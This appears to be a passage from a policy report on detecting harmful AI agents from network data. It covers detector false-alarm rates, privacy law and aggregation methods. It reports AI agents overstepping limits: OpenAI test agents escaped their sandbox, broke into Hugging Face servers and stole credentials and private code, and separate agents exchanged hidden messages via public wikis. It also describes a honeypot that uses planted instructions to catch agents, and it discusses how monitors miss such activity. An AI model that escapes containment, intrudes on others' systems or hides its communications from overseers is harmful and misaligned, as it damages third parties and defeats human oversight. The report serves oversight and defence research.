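Better recall would hardly improve precision. Finding all 100 malicious sessions would raise it only from 0.08% to 0.09%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise no more than 85 false alarms a day, a false positive rate of 8.5 in a million. The measured rate is about 1,300 times higher.

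Five of the other methods that Li and colleagues tested raised no false alarms in only 189 harmless runs. A method that wrongly flags about 1.6% of harmless runs would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in a sample that small, and it would raise roughly 160,000 a day here.

Researchers would need about 350,000 harmless runs with no false alarms to show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 8.5 in a million. Li and colleagues spent $2,176.50 collecting 3,114 runs, or about 70 cents each, so a test of that size might cost a quarter of a million dollars. A regulator could afford this, but making the runs as varied as what people actually do with agents would be harder. A detector could pass the test and still fail on a common task that the test left out.

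### Using more than one signal

An operator could reduce the false alarms by investigating only sessions that several detectors had flagged. Each alarm from a detector with these error rates multiplies the odds that a session is malicious by 0.85 / 0.011, or about 77. The odds start at 1 to 99,999, so one alarm leaves them very low, but further independent alarms raise them quickly:

| Alarms required | Malicious sessions found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
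|---|---|---|---|
| One | 85 | 110,000 | 0.08% |
| Two | 72 | 1,210 | 5.6% |
| Three | 61 | 13 | 82% |

Requiring three alarms would miss 39 of the 100 malicious sessions, but a small team could check the rest.

The calculation assumes that a harmless session that triggers one detector is no more likely than any other harmless session to trigger the second. Two detectors that use the same packet timings would probably break this assumption, because an unusual but harmless session could trigger both. If half of the first detector's false alarms also triggered the second, 55,000 false alarms would remain, and only 0.13% of the alarms would be real. A website's record of failed logins is more likely to be independent of packet timing. But to combine the two, someone would have to match the operator's session with the website's visitor.

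Several alarms about the same target can also be informative. A website that received 1,000 of the 10 million sessions would normally produce about 11 false alarms a day. If all 100 malicious sessions attacked that site, they would add 85 more, which the operator might notice. A single attacker would add at most one. Even the large jump could have an innocent cause, such as an update that changed how a popular agent used the site.

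The same detector is much more useful once an investigator has a lead. Suppose a victim reports a suspicious address, and the operator finds 200 sessions that contacted it, 20 of them malicious. That is almost the same proportion of malicious sessions as in the test by Li and colleagues, so about 89% of the detector's alarms would again be real. Network data should therefore be better for investigating known incidents than for discovering unknown ones.

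### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models on ExploitGym, a collection of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they got out through a server that supplied their software packages, then looked for the test's solutions at Hugging Face.

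OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's own technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of nearly three a minute. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the test.

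Both companies published detailed accounts, so it is possible to compare when each of them noticed something:

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team | The team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI | A monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network entry points to see which respond. Staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test need not stop |
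| 5 July | OpenAI | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of the package server. They replaced it and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face | Its security team detected the intrusion and cut off the agents' network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | It disclosed the intrusion publicly, without knowing which model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected |
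| 19 July | OpenAI | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity involving internal accounts. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Both companies | They realised that they were investigating the same incident |

OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July. The dates of its internal alerts come from the company's own account. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July, but its work did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident.

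### How the companies made the connection

The alert on 19 July was about an attack on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI describes as separate from the events that led to the breach at Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI staff examined files from an account on an outside storage service that the agents had used. They found Hugging Face credentials there and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them.

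Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its own investigators had found that an attacker had taken them. The investigators had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible because it had asked for the credentials to be revoked.

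A network provider would have had trouble finding the same links. Encryption would have hidden the credentials, and usually the storage account's name, from a DNS resolver or network operator. A resolver's logs could have included the hostname, but only if a machine had looked it up through that resolver. Someone would also have needed a reason to compare OpenAI's traffic with Hugging Face's.

The earlier alerts show that detecting an incident is not enough to stop it. OpenAI's tool detected a port sweep, which is a network signal, two weeks before the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff identified the test that had caused it but let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI might have responded the same way to an identical alert from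 an outside provider.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection of the intrusion to a language model that sorted through security data and to the correlation of several signals. But noze's summary of the later timeline, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, reports that several security systems produced signals during the attack and that nobody combined them while it was under way.

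Both accounts can be true if the correlation worked but came late. The agents first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server early on Saturday 11 July, and their last recorded action was almost 58 hours later, on Monday afternoon. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests the weekend may have slowed the response.

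The number of actions also made the attack harder to follow. According to extracts from Hugging Face's timeline, reposted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, most of the agents' attempts failed and the successful route was hidden among them. Hugging Face therefore had a version of the base-rate problem, even though it was looking at one attack on its own servers.

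Hugging Face knew by 16 July that it was dealing with AI agents. Its disclosure describes many thousands of actions across short-lived computing environments, apparently directed by software built for security research. But Hugging Face did not know whether the agents used a commercial model or one that anyone could download. OpenAI identified the models only after connecting the breach with its own tests.

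### What outside providers could have seen

The agents sent instructions and results through ordinary public services, such as sites for sharing text and files, so they did not need their own servers. One of their bases was a container (an isolated computing environment) that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal used to test submitted code. On the compromised Hugging Face servers, a program checked every five seconds for new instructions in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site.

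Hugging Face's accounts support the last row of the table below. The other rows are inferences from what OpenAI and Hugging Face published about the traffic.

| Observer | What it could have seen | Why it might not have reacted |
|---|---|---|
| DNS resolver | Names of the public services, and some lookups for Hugging Face's database servers on 12 July | Harmless software looks up most of the same names |
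| Network operator | Addresses, volumes, the five-second rhythm and a download of 731 megabytes | Many programs poll regularly, and Hugging Face distributes large files |
| CDN | Requests to any of the sites it served, including the accounts used and repeated fetches of one file | It would see part of the activity, and many requests carried valid credentials |
| Compute host | The container's outgoing connections and processor use, and perhaps its commands | The customer's application was meant to run code that other people submitted |
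| Victim | Commands, stolen credentials and connections inside its network | The signals were on separate systems, among thousands of failed attempts |

The polling would have been especially hard to detect at a DNS resolver, because the server could reuse stored DNS answers for most requests. The program might even have caused no extra lookups, since a Hugging Face server that processes datasets probably contacts the company's site anyway.

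A network operator would have had better evidence of the large download, which contained a private file connected with the test. A router that recorded one packet in 1,000 would still have captured nearly 500 of the download's packets. The operator could have estimated the download's size and seen where it went, but could not have seen that the file was private or that the agent had used a forged credential to get it.

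Knowing the rules an agent is supposed to follow can matter more for detecting an incident than where the observer sits on the network. OpenAI had replaced the package server, and it dates the agents' first successful connection after that to 00:06 UTC on 8 July, when they reached an open-source project's public bug tracker. To an outside operator, this would have looked like a developer reading about a bug. OpenAI knew that these agents were not supposed to contact the internet directly, so it could have set an alert for such connections and expected few false positives. It has since limited outgoing connections from its research machines to approved destinations and added alerts for attempts to get around the limits.

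The agents' use of link shorteners may have been conspicuous from outside. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* reports that they created nearly a million shortened links between 9 and 13 July, or about 2.3 a second if spread evenly over five full days. A link-shortening service, or a CDN in front of it, could plausibly have noticed this and limited the requests, but it might have mistaken them for ordinary spam.

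The timeline may be missing some of what the agents did, since a million links is more than 50 times the number of actions that Hugging Face recovered. A single action could also have started a script that created thousands of links. If Hugging Face could not recover everything with its own logs and some of the agents' logs, an outside provider would probably have recovered much less.

Neither OpenAI's technical report nor Hugging Face's disclosure credits a DNS resolver, network operator or CDN with detecting the intrusion. Hugging Face credits its own security data, and OpenAI credits its internal monitoring. OpenAI quotes Modal as confirming that its platform was not compromised, but this does not show whether Modal noticed the misuse of its customer's container. A provider could have blocked some requests without knowing that they belonged to a larger attack, or noticed the attack and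 not disclosed it publicly.

According to noze, Hugging Face used network flow logs after the incident to rule out bulk copying of an internal database that the agents had read. Flow logs could not show the contents of smaller transfers. An initial search of the company's logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators later recovered by decoding the agents' messages.

A network provider's records could also help if agents interfered with a company's own monitoring. On 19 July, the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to alter its logs. If they had, a provider's separate connection records could have exposed gaps or contradictions in those logs.

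The developer's own data were probably better for early warning. OpenAI has since extended monitoring of its models' written reasoning to more of its research, and estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate with the benefit of hindsight. Still, the reasoning could reveal an agent's plan to break out, whereas a network provider would see at most the connections that followed.

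Outsiders can sometimes discover misbehaving agents without traffic data. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes a separate case that four researchers reported in September. Agents working on a web research test had exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks by editing public wikis. Anyone who found the pages could read the messages, but an operator carrying the traffic would have seen encrypted visits to a wiki.

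### A rise across many networks

A regulator may be less interested in finding each attack than in knowing whether attacks are becoming more common. A provider's total number of alarms would be a poor guide to this, because most of the alarms can be false. In the earlier example, a tenfold rise in malicious sessions, from 100 to 1,000, would increase the total only from about 110,080 to 110,840, or 0.7%. The total would rise about as much if the false positive rate went from 1.1% to 1.108%, and a new version of a popular agent could easily change that rate by more.

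Reports from victims avoid some of this noise. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The agency said that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers had used what the NCSC calls "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs, originally designed to help organisations test their own defences, use AI agents to search for weaknesses and try to exploit them.

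In these cases, the evidence of AI involvement comes mainly from identifying the attacker's software. The NCSC named Artex as the most prominent framework and listed five others. If investigators establish that an attacker used Artex, they have good reason to think an AI agent took part, even if they cannot tell which language model it used. The FBI had separately warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex, which makes it less likely that the NCSC misread a few unusual cases.

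The size of the rise is much less clear. Martin's article gives neither the number of incidents nor the standard of evidence for counting one as AI-assisted. The intrusion at Hugging Face and the warnings about Artex may have made victims more likely to look for signs of AI, so some of the increase could come from better recognition. Attacks that nobody discovered or reported would also be missing.

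The timing is also hard to interpret. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that companies were finding far more software flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. Evidence of the rise may have taken about two months to accumulate. Both statements could also be accurate, since the AI-assisted attacks exploited familiar weaknesses rather than newly discovered flaws.

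The NCSC considers the activity of these frameworks noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that future ones may be stealthier. The noise should help network operators and CDNs notice attacks, but it won't necessarily help them tell which ones involve AI, because conventional scanning programs also try large numbers of addresses and passwords. A provider could block both kinds of attack and still have no reliable count of the AI-assisted ones.

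### A server with no ordinary visitors

A honeypot is a server set up to attract attackers. It has no real users, so almost every login attempt is suspicious, and researchers only need to work out which of the attackers are AI agents.

In October 2024, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, put a honeypot online, which is a server set up to attract attackers. *LLM Agent Honeypot*, by Reworr and Volkov, describes how they planted instructions in the text that the server showed to visitors. A language model might follow the instructions, whereas a conventional attack script would ignore them. They also measured how quickly each visitor responded, since a person who understood the instructions would usually take longer than a language model. They counted a visitor that followed the instructions and replied quickly as a potential AI agent.

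In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks and eight potential AI agents. MIT Technology Review's *Cyberattacks by AI agents are coming* reported in April 2025 that attempts had passed 11 million. There were still eight potential agents, two of which Palisade had confirmed. Researchers can examine eight cases by hand, unlike the 110,000 daily alarms in the earlier example.

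These counts are from more than a year before the rise that the NCSC reported, so they can't be used to confirm or contradict it. A network of honeypots running the same tests throughout 2026 could have provided an independent check. Its operators would have had to watch for changes in the agents, because a newer model that ignored planted instructions would lower the count even if attacks were increasing.

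A honeypot also mainly attracts attackers that scan the internet for any vulnerable server. The agents in OpenAI's test went to Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might hold the answers, so they would have had no reason to visit Palisade's server.

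## Privacy limits on monitoring

A honeypot has no ordinary users, so the researchers who run one intrude on almost nobody's privacy. A resolver, network operator or CDN has to examine its human users' traffic to find agents. If 1% of a network's connections carry AI traffic, the search also covers the other 99%. False alarms add to the intrusion, because an analyst who checks one may have to look at what somebody was doing online. In the example of 10 million sessions a day, nearly all the alarms came from harmless sessions.

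The agents' own traffic is often just as revealing. An agent that books a flight sends the airline a passenger's name and travel dates. Other tasks might involve a clinic, a lawyer or a job application. Even a list of the agents someone uses can help identify their occupation. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* reports that three guesses based on the agent preferences of 49 real users included the correct occupational group, out of 12, for 69.1% of them.

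Some agent traffic isn't about any particular person, such as when a company's agent compares stock levels in two warehouses. But a provider usually can't separate this traffic from personal traffic without examining both.

### Personal data and confidentiality in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which means any information about an identified or identifiable person. An internet provider can match a household's IP address to a subscriber, so its flow records for that household are normally personal data. The provider may still monitor traffic if it has a legal ground, such as a legitimate interest, which can include network security when the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The GDPR also makes some allowances for research and gives extra protection to data on matters such as health and religion.

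Companies that carry communications face a stricter rule. The European Union's *Directive on privacy and electronic communications* (2002), usually called the ePrivacy Directive, requires member states to prohibit the interception or surveillance of communications unless the users consent or a law authorises it. The prohibition also covers "the related traffic data", meaning data that a provider processes to convey a communication or bill for it. The directive therefore still applies to operators when communications are encrypted, since it protects addresses and timing as well as content.

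Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, a provider must erase or anonymize traffic data once it no longer needs them to transmit the communication. The directive makes exceptions for billing and, with consent, for marketing and extra services. It also requires providers to secure their services, and it lists fraud detection and traffic management among the jobs for which staff may handle traffic data. It does not list research, so an operator that kept a year of flow records to study AI agents would probably need its customers' consent or a law that specifically allowed it.

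The directive clearly applies to an internet provider. How far it applies to a CDN is less clear, since a CDN decrypts requests on behalf of a website that is itself a party to the communication. But a separate provision requires consent to read information stored on a user's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. Data protection authorities apply that provision to device fingerprinting as well as cookies, so it can affect the scripts that websites and CDNs use to recognise agents.

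The closest precedent for searching private communications for a rare harm is the detection of child sexual abuse. Online services needed an exemption from the ePrivacy rules to look for it voluntarily. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that members voted on 9 July 2026 for a more limited version of that exemption. An operator that wanted to search its customers' messages for misbehaving agents might need similar legislation, for a harm that is much harder to define.

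### The rule against monitoring specific content

EU law also restricts what internet providers may do with the traffic they examine. Article 3 of Regulation 2015/2120, *Safeguarding of open internet access*, requires them to treat all traffic equally. They may manage traffic in reasonable ways, such as giving video calls priority over downloads, but such measures "shall not monitor the specific content".

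BEREC, the group of national telecoms regulators, interprets "specific content" broadly. Its *What is traffic management and what is “equal treatment”?* defines the term as anything in the transport-layer payload, which is the part of a packet that comes after the addressing and delivery information. This includes server names, even unencrypted ones, and the names in DNS queries. On this reading, a provider could not use server names to give model calls lower priority. IP addresses, packet sizes and timing are outside the payload, but the duty of equal treatment would still prevent the provider from slowing traffic merely because an agent had sent it.

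Providers may go further to protect the security of the network, the services that run over it or users' devices, but only when and for as long as necessary. An internet provider could rely on this exception to block an agent that was attacking a website. An operator that counted agents without treating their traffic differently would probably not be managing traffic, but the ePrivacy Directive would still limit the data it could use.

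### Proposals before the EU in late 2026

Two sets of proposals could change these rules, but neither had become law by late 2026. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, partly to amend the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that under the Commission's version, data would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. That might have made it easier to give researchers flow records with customers' addresses replaced by codes.

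National governments rejected the change, as the Council of the EU announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their position keeps the test of whether anyone could identify a person by "all the means reasonably likely to be used". Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations can start only after that.

The governments also want to drop the consent requirement for reading data from a user's device for some purposes, including audience measurement and securing the device. A script that counted visits by agents might qualify as audience measurement. A script that blocked agents would fit the security exemption less well, because it protects the website rather than the visitor's device.

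The other proposal, the Digital Networks Act of January 2026, would consolidate telecoms rules, including parts of the ePrivacy Directive (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It would repeal Article 3 of the open-internet regulation and replace it with rules in the new act. In *EU's Digital Networks Act Leaves Big Tech Untouched, Sparks Net Neutrality Concerns* (Soares, 2026), the campaign group epicenter.works says the replacement is only partial and omits 18 of the 19 recitals, the explanatory passages that guide courts. The Commission maintains that it is keeping the principles of net neutrality in full.

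The act might also apply more of telecoms law to CDNs. CCIA Europe's *Digital Networks Act* (2026), a statement from a technology industry association, objects that vague wording could subject CDNs to the same rules as telecoms operators. Stecher (2026), in *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn*, makes a similar complaint about the draft report by Parliament's lead negotiator. Parliament was still working out its position in October, according to heise online's *Digital Networks Act* (2026).

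### Contents and records in US law

The main US interception statute protects the contents of communications. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*, an overview of federal law, explains that capturing other people's communications without court approval is a crime unless one party has consented. A CDN that decrypts requests for an airline can rely on the airline's consent, although some states require every party's consent.

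The US Wiretap Act defines "intercept" as acquiring a communication's contents. Flow records contain only addresses, times and volumes, so they mostly fall outside the act. However, Weiss and colleagues used traffic analysis to reconstruct the text of chatbots' replies from the lengths of encrypted tokens. It is unclear how the act would apply to a network operator that did the same.

The U.S. Code (2023) also makes an exception for providers, whose employees may intercept communications in the normal course of their work when this is necessary to provide the service or protect the provider's "rights or property". Companies that offer wire communication, which essentially means voice calls, may not monitor at random except for quality checks. That restriction doesn't mention electronic communications, the category that covers most internet data, but an internet provider would still have to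 show that its monitoring was necessary.

The Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions*, an archived guide for prosecutors, describes the exception as protecting the carrier of the communication. An internet provider could therefore inspect packets from an agent that was attacking the provider's routers, but it would have a weaker legal basis for searching customers' communications for agents that might be attacking someone else.

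US law protects records about communications much less than their contents. In 2017, Congress repealed rules that would have required internet providers to get consent before sharing customers' browsing histories. The Federal Trade Commission later studied six large providers and reported in *A Look at What ISPs Know About You* (2021) that several combined browsing data with information from their other products, and that some sorted customers into advertising groups that could reveal race or sexual orientation. Many kept data for as long as they had a business reason, and they could largely decide what counted as one. If a regulator asked such companies to classify their customers' agents, the companies would have more information to add to their customer profiles.

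The legal position depends heavily on what the provider wants to do with the data:

| Purpose | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the provider's own network | The ePrivacy Directive requires security measures, and the open-internet rule has a security exception | The provider exception can cover even contents |
| Research on agents | Traffic data generally need users' consent, anonymisation or a specific law | Contents generally need a party's consent. Federal law lets providers give other records to recipients outside government, subject to their own promises and other privacy laws |
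| Disclosure to government | National law must authorise it and be necessary and proportionate | Usually needs a subpoena, court order or warrant, with exceptions such as emergencies |

If a security team finds an agent's attack in its logs and a regulator asks for a copy, the team's right to examine the logs doesn't settle whether it may hand them over. The ePrivacy Directive requires providers to have procedures for responding to official requests and to tell the national authority, if it asks, how many they received and how they responded.

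The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly rejected laws that require providers to retain everyone's traffic data to fight crime, though it allows broader retention for threats to national security and for IP addresses. A law that made operators log all traffic in case an agent misbehaved would face the same objection.

### Monitoring as an attack on the network

Internet engineers have objected to mass monitoring whatever its legal basis. In 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how much traffic US and British intelligence agencies were collecting. The following year, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258; Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) set out the IETF's position that pervasive monitoring is a technical attack that protocol designers should mitigate where possible. *IETF Issues RFC 7258 Declaring That Pervasive Monitoring Is An Attack* (Robachevsky, 2014) describes such monitoring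 as widespread and often covert collection of communication data.

In "Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack" (RFC 7258), Farrell and Tschofenig use "attack" to describe the technique, regardless of motive. They argue that the same techniques work for any observer, so engineers can't defend against malicious observers while leaving traffic open to well-meaning ones. If AI agents marked their packets for oversight in a way that every network operator could read, a criminal or a foreign intelligence service on the same path could read the marks too. A signature inside the encrypted request, as in Web Bot Auth, avoids the problem because only the website and its CDN receive it.

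Network operators replied that they need to see some of what encryption hides. *Effects of Pervasive Encryption on Operators* (RFC 8404; Moriarty and Morton, 2018) describes how operators had used unencrypted information, for example to trace faults and detect attacks. Moriarty, then at Dell EMC, and Morton, then at AT&T, argue that making networks unmanageable is "not an acceptable outcome" and call for a balance.

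RFC 7258 and RFC 8404 conflict less than their titles suggest, since RFC 7258 also accepts that networks must remain manageable. But RFC 7258 states best practice, whereas RFC 8404 is only informational, and later standards such as encrypted DNS and Encrypted Client Hello have hidden more from operators. An operator can still diagnose a fault by capturing a few connections for an hour. A permanent record of which households run which agents would be much closer to the monitoring that the IETF wants protocols to prevent.

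### How long resolvers keep their logs

Public DNS resolvers compete partly on privacy, and some have promised to keep very little:

| Resolver | Records of individual lookups |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 | Logs without full client addresses, deleted within 25 hours |
| Google Public DNS | Temporary logs with full client addresses, usually deleted within 24 to 48 hours, and longer-lasting logs with an approximate location instead |
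| Quad9, a Swiss non-profit | No stored client addresses |

Outsiders can't check such promises from the answers a resolver returns. Cloudflare hired the accounting firm KPMG to audit its systems and published the results in 2020. KPMG largely confirmed the promises, but also found that Cloudflare's routers captured up to 0.05% of the requests passing through them, including resolver users' addresses. Cloudflare said it kept this sample for a limited time to fix network problems and stop attacks. An audit is therefore stronger evidence than a written policy, although it covers only the systems and period examined.

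Deleting logs quickly protects users from leaks and later demands for their data, but it also limits investigations. The intrusion at Hugging Face ran from 9 to 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. By then, a resolver that deleted its logs within 25 hours would have had no records of individual lookups from the attack. An investigator would have needed to request the logs no later than a day after the agents' last action.

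### What aggregation can protect

Providers can keep totals longer than logs, because the ePrivacy Directive lets them keep traffic data that they have made anonymous. But two totals together can reveal what a single household did. Suppose a provider reports that 12,000 households in a city used a coding agent yesterday, and also reports 11,999 for the same city without one isolated farm. Anyone can subtract the second figure from the first and learn that the farm used an agent. A rule against publishing small counts would not prevent this, because both counts are large.

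Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, limits what anyone can learn from published figures about a single household, whatever else they know. Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ only in whether they include one household. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

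P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.5, no result can be more than e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely with the farm's record as without it. Someone who was 50% sure that the farm had used an agent could become at most 62% sure after seeing the result (1.65 / 2.65).

The Laplace mechanism is a standard way to achieve this for a count. The provider adds random noise that is most likely to be close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative. The noise has a scale b, calculated as:

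b = sensitivity / ε

Sensitivity is the most that one household can change the count. If each household counts once, the sensitivity is 1, and with ε = 0.5 the noise scale b is 1 / 0.5 = 2. The chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−t/b), so the noise exceeds 6 about 5% of the time (e^−3 ≈ 0.05).

| True count | Range of 95% of published values | Largest error in that range |
|---|---|---|
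| 12,000 | 11,994 to 12,006 | 0.05% |
| 120 | 114 to 126 | 5% |
| 3 | −3 to 9 | 200% |

The noise leaves the count of 12,000 as useful as before but makes the count of 3 nearly useless, because there is an 11% chance that it comes out as zero or less, and the same chance that a true count of zero comes out as 3 or more. A rise from 12,000 to 12,600 households would be unmistakable, but a rise from 3 to 6 would be smaller than the typical noise in a comparison of two days. Finer detail also makes counts less reliable. If the provider split the 12,000 households among 1,000 districts, each district would have an average of 12, with noise of up to 6 either way.

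Repeated publication weakens the privacy guarantee because the ε values add up. For a household that uses an agent every day, thirty daily counts at 0.5 each total 15, which gives almost no protection. To keep the month's total at 0.5, the provider would have to add noise with a scale of 60 to each daily count. The daily error would be up to about 180, which is only 1.5% of 12,000.

If the provider counts sessions instead of households, it has to cap how many it counts from each household, because one household might run thousands. With a cap of 50, the sensitivity is 50, the scale is 100, and the error is up to about 300. The cap also removes an important warning sign, since a household with a runaway agent that opened 10,000 sessions would add no more to the total than a household with 50.

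A different choice of noise would not avoid this conflict, because differential privacy guarantees that one household's data hardly affect the result, and an incident caused by a single user's agent may appear in only one household's data. Setting ε = 5 reduces the noise scale to 0.2 and makes a count of 3 clear, but an observer who began with even odds about a household could then become more than 99% sure.

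Incidents that affect many people can still be detected despite the noise that differential privacy adds. If an agent defrauded 5,000 households and the provider could recognise the victims, their number would stand out from the noise. Differential privacy restricts only what the provider releases, so its security staff could still search the raw records for a single attack where the law allows, but they could not share its details under the same privacy guarantee.

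### Adding up counts from several providers

Providers may be unwilling to show their figures even to one another. With secure aggregation, they can compute a total without revealing what each contributed. Suppose providers A, B and C have counted 5,000, 4,000 and 3,000 agents:

1. Each pair of providers secretly agrees on a random number between 0 and 99,999. A and B choose 61,204, A and C choose 17,950, and B and C choose 88,431.
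2. In each pair, one provider adds the number to its count and the other subtracts it.
3. Each provider adds or subtracts 100,000 until its result lies between 0 and 99,999, then sends the result to a coordinator.

| Provider | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 + 61,204 + 17,950 | 84,154 |
| B | 4,000 − 61,204 + 88,431 | 31,227 |
| C | 3,000 − 17,950 − 88,431 | 96,619 |

The coordinator adds the three numbers to get 212,000, then removes multiples of 100,000, which leaves 12,000. This is the correct total because the random numbers cancel out. Each number sent looks random on its own, so the coordinator can't learn a provider's count from that provider's number alone. But A and B could work out C's count by subtracting their own counts from the total. If C dropped out before sending its number, the random numbers would not cancel, so practical systems need a way to recover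 from failures.

The total may also count the same agent more than once. A cloud agent that visited customers of all three providers would count three times. To remove duplicates, the providers would need a shared identifier for each agent, which someone could also use to track the agent's user across providers.

Secure aggregation hides each provider's count but doesn't protect the people counted in the total. If two providers report zero and the third reports one, the published total shows that there was a single case. To obscure this, the providers can add Laplace noise to their counts before sending them. If each of the three adds noise with a scale of 2, the typical error in the total is 4.9, compared with 2.8 if noise were added only once, to the total. The larger error makes rare incidents even harder to detect.

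Mistakes are also harder to find. If C sent a figure based on 30,000 agents instead of 3,000, the total would be 39,000 and nobody could tell which provider was responsible. Akamai's inconsistent growth figures were discovered because the company had published both.

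## What network data can add to oversight

Totals that protect the privacy of individual households can show trends across a network, but they can't be used to find a particular agent. In June 2026, through the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, Bollinger and colleagues published the most complete plan so far for finding harmful agents from outside the companies that build them. They consider two dangers. The first is that an agent escapes from the system where it was running and gathers money or computing power. The second is that an agent given legitimate access by an institution gradually goes beyond its assigned task.

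The paper lists 12 kinds of evidence and rates how feasible each is to detect and how valuable it would be. The last column is an inference about network providers, not one of the paper's ratings.

| Evidence | Feasibility | Value | Could network providers see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that users publish of agents misbehaving | High | High | No |
| Far more effort or skill than the task needs | High | High | Rarely |
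| Traffic to model services | Medium | High | Yes |
| Plausible explanations that hide what an agent did | Medium | High | No |
| Unexpected connections, or an agent copying itself | Low (high with regulatory access) | High | Partly |
| Budgets, purchases and official filings | High | Medium | No |
| Public code and leaked keys | High | Medium | No |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium | No |
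| Vendors' security practices | Medium | Medium | No |
| Habits in choosing domain names and cloud companies | Medium | Medium | Partly |
| Unusual chains of decisions | Medium | Medium | Rarely |
| Activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low | Yes |

Two kinds of evidence score high on both measures, and neither depends much on network data. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, based on published work and 14 interviews, only four of which informed the chapter on infrastructure.

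Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitor that would collect such evidence and warn governments and researchers, but would not regulate companies or respond to incidents. Governments, universities, civil society groups and individual analysts could contribute. Charitable foundations would provide most of the money, about $50 million over the first two to three years, and AI companies would provide none.

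The monitor would have no power to demand data. One interviewee called voluntary sharing "deeply unlikely" and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get the data. The monitor would need it to track traffic to model services, because anyone can look up some of a service's addresses, but only companies on the network path can see who connects to them. The paper's summary says this traffic can be monitored without privileged access, but the paper itself lists network flow data among the records that private companies hold and outsiders can't easily get.

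### Is traffic to model services the best place to look?

One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". The argument has four steps:

1. The most capable models need at least eight to 16 specialised processors, and some need 72 or more.
2. Few companies can run them at scale.
3. An agent that relies on such a model must send its model calls to one of those companies.
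4. An observer can therefore find the agent by watching connections to their addresses.

The first three steps concern where the computing happens. The fourth also requires that the harmful agent use one of these models, that its calls cross a network where someone can recognise them, and that those calls stand out from everyone else's.

This kind of monitoring misses agents that run on local models. Several interviewees doubted that such agents were a near-term threat, and one described models on computers costing under $5,000 as "really not that smart". But *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that same June. They used publicly available local models to power a worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. The demonstration shows that an agent can be dangerous without one of the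 most capable models.

Calls to AI models are harder to recognise when they go through an intermediary, a service that resells many developers' models or passes on calls to them. *Detecting Shadow AI*, the study of agents on company computers, lists 184 names and address ranges that AI software contacts. Only 50 belong to model providers, and another 40 belong to intermediaries. An operator that sees a connection to an intermediary can't tell which model is behind it.

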